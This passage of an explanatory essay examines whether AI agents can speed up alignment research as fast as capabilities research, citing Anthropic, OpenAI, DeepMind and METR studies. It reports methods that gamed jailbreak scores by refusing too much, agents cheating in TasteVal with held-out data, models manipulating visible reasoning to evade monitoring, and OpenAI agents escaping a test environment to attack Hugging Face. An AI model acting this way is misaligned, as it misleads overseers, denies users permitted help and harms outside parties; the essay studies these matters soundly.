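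The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents' best methods from several runs closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for the human ideas. But the human researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. Taking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the result. If 150 methods all truly closed 50% of the gap, and measurement error typically moved each score by 5 points, the highest score would be about 63%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. They think it shows that agents can quickly supply promising methods for people to refine.

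The entries for deception suggest that people and agents had similar ideas. A small model may correctly answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra when there is no pressure, but say it is Sydney when a user offers a tip for the answer they want to hear. The best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer with and without pressure. The agents' method added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true or false. The model learned to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything. This is a sensible refinement of a known approach, as was most of the agents' work. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of their methods built on a single published technique.

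Chen and colleagues also ran the agents 30 times starting from a human idea and 30 times without one. The human ideas made no clear difference. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, because within about 20 methods the agents had drifted back towards the same approach. But in the April study, different starting points had helped a lot. It isn't clear why the results differ, because the two studies used different models and problems, and the agents in the August study all began with a thorough survey of the literature.

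### One Claude model trains another

In the most ambitious part of the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve a commercial model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could write training data but couldn't invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet's best dataset had only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data.

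This is a much more realistic test than training a tiny Qwen model, and the result is impressive for two and a half days of work. But it doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet was optimising the same Petri audit that produced the final score, while Anthropic's training also has to address problems outside the ten in the audit. The early version had already been trained on some alignment data. We also don't know whether Sonnet's improvements would survive the long reinforcement learning that makes a model better at other tasks.

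It is also only a mild case of a weak model supervising a strong one. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158. People supervising a system far more capable than themselves would face a much larger gap.

### Who chose the benchmarks?

Agents can now do a lot of the work on alignment problems that already have a good way to score results. In both experiments, however, people chose the problem and decided how to measure success. For the August study, they inspected roughly 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand before accepting a benchmark, to check that its answers were correct and that it provoked the behaviour in question.

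When Chen and colleagues gave agents only one benchmark for prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on it. The method closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark for the same problem and widened the gap by 12% on a third, although it did well on a fourth. The researchers repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams, each using a different benchmark. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero.

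A bad measure can also reward the wrong behaviour. The easiest way to resist jailbreaks is to refuse nearly everything, and some methods did this. On one benchmark, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for methods that didn't. Chen and colleagues had anticipated this and rejected the methods that refused too much. In larger experiments that scored ten kinds of harm at once, they also had to check that the model was still coherent, because a judge would rate nonsense as harmless. An agent given only the safety score would have had no reason to avoid either result.

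Bowkis and colleagues worry most about research tasks where human judgement is unreliable. Chen and colleagues reply that the ten problems they studied are comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks can be used to test whether a fix works. This is a reasonable answer for those problems, but someone still has to judge first whether a benchmark measures deception, and a mistake there would affect every method the agents found. Benchmarks also don't exist for failures that nobody has noticed or that are too rare to show up in a test.

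Neither experiment asked agents to choose the measure, so we don't know how well they would do it. Chen and colleagues suggest automating part of the job with a tool that could turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Anthropic hopes, more ambitiously, that better weak-to-strong methods could be used to train agents to judge fuzzy tasks. Such methods would also have to work on tasks where nobody can check the result. The April methods give little reason to expect this so far, since one of the two tested on code made results worse.

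No outside group appears to have published a replication of either experiment, although Anthropic released the code for both. The August study partly follows up on the April study, but two of its three authors worked on both, and Claude models served as researchers, monitors and auditors. An independent team could test how much the results depend on Claude by using other models in these roles.

### Judging arguments and research proposals

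There seems to be no comparable test in which agents carry out conceptual alignment research from start to finish. In the closest tests, models judge arguments written by others. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three of these tests into a single score. The most important, LMCA, has 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated how good each argument was, which is easier to agree on than whether the position is true. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100.

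The other two tests cover logical consistency and decision theory. A consistent model should never, for example, give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and the others 20% each. Because experts don't fully agree with each other, even an excellent judge would score only about 85 on LMCA, so the highest realistic score on the index is:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

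In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will begin to approach the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

This is encouraging for Carlsmith's plan, which needs a reliable way to judge conceptual work. But Cooper personally rated nearly all of the arguments, so the score mostly measures agreement with one researcher and, to a lesser extent, a few colleagues. Alignment researchers disagree a lot, so other experts might have rated the same arguments differently. Conceptual research also requires coming up with better arguments as well as recognising weak ones, and the index doesn't yet measure the ability to come up with them.

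Models did much worse at choosing between research plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score proposals for experiments, then tested whether models preferred the same ones. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77%.

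The human figure covers only pairs on which the researchers felt confident and saw a clear difference. Before they discussed the proposals with each other, their estimated agreement was just 53%. Good judgement about safety research is therefore hard to measure even in people, and a model that disagrees with the majority isn't always wrong.

Models judge proposals worse than people do, yet human ideas didn't help the agents in August. This may be because bad judgement does little harm when each idea takes half an hour to test. Five agents working in parallel can try 150 ideas in about 15 hours of training time. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when a model has been working on a task for days. If each test took three days, the same 150 ideas would take three months, and it would matter much more which ones the agents tried first.

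## Would alignment research keep pace with AI development?

Whether alignment research is fast enough depends on how fast capabilities research is moving. Three months is a long time to spend testing 150 ideas if AI systems change a lot in the meantime, but not if they barely change.

Suppose agents make capabilities research four times faster and conceptual alignment research 1.3 times faster. In three months, capabilities research would make a year's worth of progress at the old pace (3 × 4 = 12 months), while conceptual alignment research would make about four months' worth (3 × 1.3 = 3.9 months). Although alignment researchers would be working faster, they would have done only about a third as much conceptual work by the time a system that used to take a year to build arrived as they would have without AI.

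The same calculation works for any pair of speed-ups:

alignment progress per year's worth of capabilities progress = 12 months × (alignment speed-up ÷ capabilities speed-up)

| Capabilities speed-up | Conceptual alignment speed-up | Calendar months for a year's worth of capabilities progress | Months' worth of conceptual alignment progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
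| 4 | 1.3 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

Conceptual alignment researchers would be far better prepared if capabilities research sped up by a factor of only 1.25 and they got no help from AI than if capabilities research sped up by a factor of 4 and their own work by 1.3. Even if both sped up by a factor of 4, people would have only three months, instead of a year, to read the results and act on them. A company board that meets every quarter would meet once in that time instead of four times.

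To keep pace, alignment research must be adequate for each level of AI capability when that level arrives. Nobody knows how much work each level will require, and there is no exact way to measure whether alignment is moving "as fast as" capabilities. Suppose the next generation of AI will be safe to use only if researchers have a reliable test for scheming. If developing the test would take two months of conceptual work at the old rate, 3.9 months' worth is more than enough, even though alignment is moving much more slowly than capabilities. If it would take three years, even equal speed-ups wouldn't be enough. Progress in one part of alignment also can't make up for a gap in another. For example, researchers could find a hundred new ways to prevent jailbreaks and still have no test for scheming.

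### How fast is AI research speeding up?

The fourfold speed-up is an invented figure. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate. At that pace, a year's worth of progress would take a little over six months. Other companies' accounts of their own research differ a lot.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August 2026, its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at list prices. Researchers also asked each other for less help. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for people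 with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

Spending has grown since then. *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half…* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users were running up bills of $23,000 a day by November. But these figures measure effort, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much research. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than a year earlier, so agents may be only part of the reason.

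The success rates in OpenAI's November post come closer to measuring what agents can do. The rates were 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks, 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for code that serves models, so agents' abilities are uneven even within one field and one company. In the six months before September, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law implies.

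The September figures cover OpenAI's whole research organisation, so they don't show whether safety teams gain as much as everyone else, a gap that Chan and colleagues pointed out.

Google DeepMind has given two accounts that seem to conflict. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Agents had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between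 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people.

Both accounts could be true. Agents might help turn a design into a product faster without speeding up the whole path from an idea to a better model. Four variants in five weeks do not amount to four generations. The company also has reasons to play down acceleration in a safety report, where finding more of it could require stricter safeguards, and to play it up in a newspaper interview.

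Outside tests also give a mixed picture. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these abilities are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. Both conclusions can be true, because a model can improve quickly and still be unable to automate AI R&D.

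Timing people is a more direct way to measure speed. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the pilot compared a better model with a weaker one, it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. The result also comes from a single task that is unusually easy to check, since anyone can time a script.

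### Choosing which experiments to run

Writing code faster helps less if researchers have to wait for computing power. They can learn more from the same amount of computing power by choosing better experiments, and AI models have recently become very good at this.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, separated the choice of experiments from the coding. The model under test got a research problem, such as choosing data for training a language model, and described an experiment in words. A fixed coding agent then carried it out and reported the results, and the model decided what to try next. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked through the same coding agent, and took the best human attempt at each of the eight tasks as the standard. They scored models by how much less computing they needed:

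compute multiplier = computing the expert needed to reach a result ÷ computing the model needed to reach it

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would take about 17 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The model cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

The multiplier of the best available models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. But the quality of their final results, compared with the expert's, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Newer models reach a good result much sooner, but their results at the end of the 40 hours have improved much less.

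If models improve this quickly at choosing experiments for real AI research, computing power will hold back capabilities research less than many people expect. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecast. Its probability of a runaway acceleration driven by better research judgement alone rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this substitution as naive, and it extends a trend that is only about a year old. They also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, where we expect agents to do best.

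### Would alignment gain as much?

There are good reasons to think alignment research might keep pace with AI development. Alignment researchers use the same models and coding agents as capabilities researchers and can run their experiments on the same equipment. People can also move between the two kinds of work. An agent that gets better at debugging failed training runs helps both groups. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, and Anthropic's agents have already found fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour. Alignment experiments also often need less computing power, so once agents have made coding fast, alignment researchers could spend less time waiting for results than capabilities researchers and gain more from automation.

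If alignment research falls behind, the lag might correct itself. According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing constraint on AI progress. If companies refuse to run systems they can't monitor, capabilities research has to wait for alignment research. OpenAI did something like this in summer 2026, after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. But that attack was obvious, and a mistake in how researchers think about corrigibility might cause no visible trouble until much later.

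The main reason to expect capabilities research to gain more is that its feedback is easier to get and, as Griffin argued, safer. Developers can use benchmarks as rewards when they train research agents, so the agents should improve fastest at work that a benchmark can score. Baig and colleagues write that automating safety research will require models to do well at tasks that are hard to verify, such as proposing or evaluating research ideas.

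The two tests of research judgement fit this pattern. Opus 5.5 outdid the experts at choosing experiments in TasteVal, but no model that Baig and colleagues tested judged safety proposals as well as people did. However, the tests also differed in feedback. Models in TasteVal saw each experiment's result and could change course, whereas models and people had to judge the safety proposals in advance. One reader of the Baig study worked out that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that the model had written very little reasoning and couldn't search the web, so neither had much chance to form a considered opinion. TasteVal also covers some alignment work, including making models resist adversarial prompts. Quick feedback may therefore matter more than whether the subject is alignment or capabilities, but capabilities research has more of it.

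Progress in capabilities can also undo progress in alignment. Companies look for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes as it works. Pachocki warns that this method is becoming less reliable, because advanced models can manipulate what they write and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any reasoning. Alignment researchers then have to replace the method before they can make further progress. Capabilities researchers rarely have this problem, since a better model doesn't usually make earlier training methods stop working.

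Empirical alignment research will probably stay fairly close to capabilities research, because it shares both the tools and much of the feedback. Conceptual research shares only the tools, so it is much more likely to fall behind. Of the three main proposals for preventing that, two would speed up alignment research and one would slow capabilities research.

### Making alignment questions checkable

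If agents do best when they can check their work, researchers could rewrite alignment questions to make the answers checkable. For example, an agent's answer to "Does this model have a hidden goal?" can't ordinarily be scored. But researchers could train some models to have hidden goals, mix them with ordinary ones, and score agents on how many they identify. Because the experimenters would know the right answers, agents could practise thousands of times. A company can do this without waiting for its competitors, and other researchers can use each new test for as long as models can't recognise it.

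The same approach might work for research judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn scored models on the results of the experiments they proposed, not on whether experts liked the proposals. Safety researchers could carry out both proposals in a pair and compare what they learned. This would be slow and expensive. People would still have to decide which result was more valuable, but they would be judging finished experiments instead of plans.

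The new question may differ from the original in a way that matters. A goal that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that a model developed on its own. A fix from Anthropic's agents worked on one prompt-injection benchmark but did almost nothing on another. Agents may also break the rules to score well. In TasteVal, a third of the submissions disqualified for this involved training on data set aside for checking progress. An AI auditor found no such cheating in the final submissions of the latest models, but it could check them against written rules. For many alignment questions, writing such rules is the conceptual problem that people wanted agents to solve.

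### More computing power and people

A company could also give alignment a larger share of its resources. Suppose it now spends 90% on capabilities and 10% on alignment, and changes this to 80% and 20%. Extra resources usually bring diminishing returns, so assume that each kind of research speeds up with the square root of what it receives. The speed-ups of 4 and 1.3 then become:

capabilities: 4 × √(80 ÷ 90) = 3.8  
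conceptual alignment: 1.3 × √(20 ÷ 10) = 1.8

A year's worth of capabilities progress would then come with nearly six months' worth of conceptual alignment progress instead of four. To make the two speed-ups equal, the company would have to give alignment about 51% of its total resources.

Shifting resources from capabilities research to alignment is simple, and it helps alignment keep pace by speeding up alignment research while slowing capabilities research. It would probably help empirical work most, since more computing power allows more experiments. Conceptual research is harder to speed up this way because the field has few experienced people, and adding agents helps only if they are good at the work. The square-root assumption may therefore be too optimistic.

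It can also be hard to say what counts as alignment. One of the subjects in TasteVal is modelling human preferences, which can help a company make its systems both safer and more pleasant to use. A company that had promised to spend 20% on alignment could meet much of the target by relabelling work it was already doing, unless someone outside the company checked.

### Slowing capabilities research

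In September, Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily until they have shared safety standards. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Kahn reports that Pachocki also wants the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies.

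Slowing capabilities research would help even if nobody finds a way to speed up conceptual alignment research, and it would give people more calendar time to make decisions. Alignment researchers would also have to wait longer for better agents, but they should still make more progress for each year's worth of capabilities progress, as long as capabilities research slows by a larger factor than alignment research. For example, if the speed-up fell from 4 to 2 for capabilities research and from 1.3 to 1.2 for conceptual alignment research, each year's worth of capabilities progress would come with 7.2 months' worth of conceptual alignment progress instead of 3.9.

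The strongest argument Pachocki sees against slowing down is "the need to build defensive systems". If criminals or hostile governments are about to get dangerous AI, a company that slows down may leave people without protection. Kahn finds this circular, since it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument is strongest when only one company slows down. It is much weaker if the leading companies slow down together, or if their existing models are good enough to build the defences. That is presumably why Pachocki wants international coordination as well as voluntary restraint.

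A slowdown also has to cover the right work, because researchers can move computing power to projects it doesn't cover. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers used 17.2% more on other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

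The restriction may still have made Astra safer, which was its purpose. But a rule meant to slow capabilities research as a whole would have to limit total computing power, or require companies to use the computing power it frees for safety. OpenAI had done some of this a few weeks earlier, using most of the computing power in its Astra experiments between 20 July and 6 August to test safety and security improvements.
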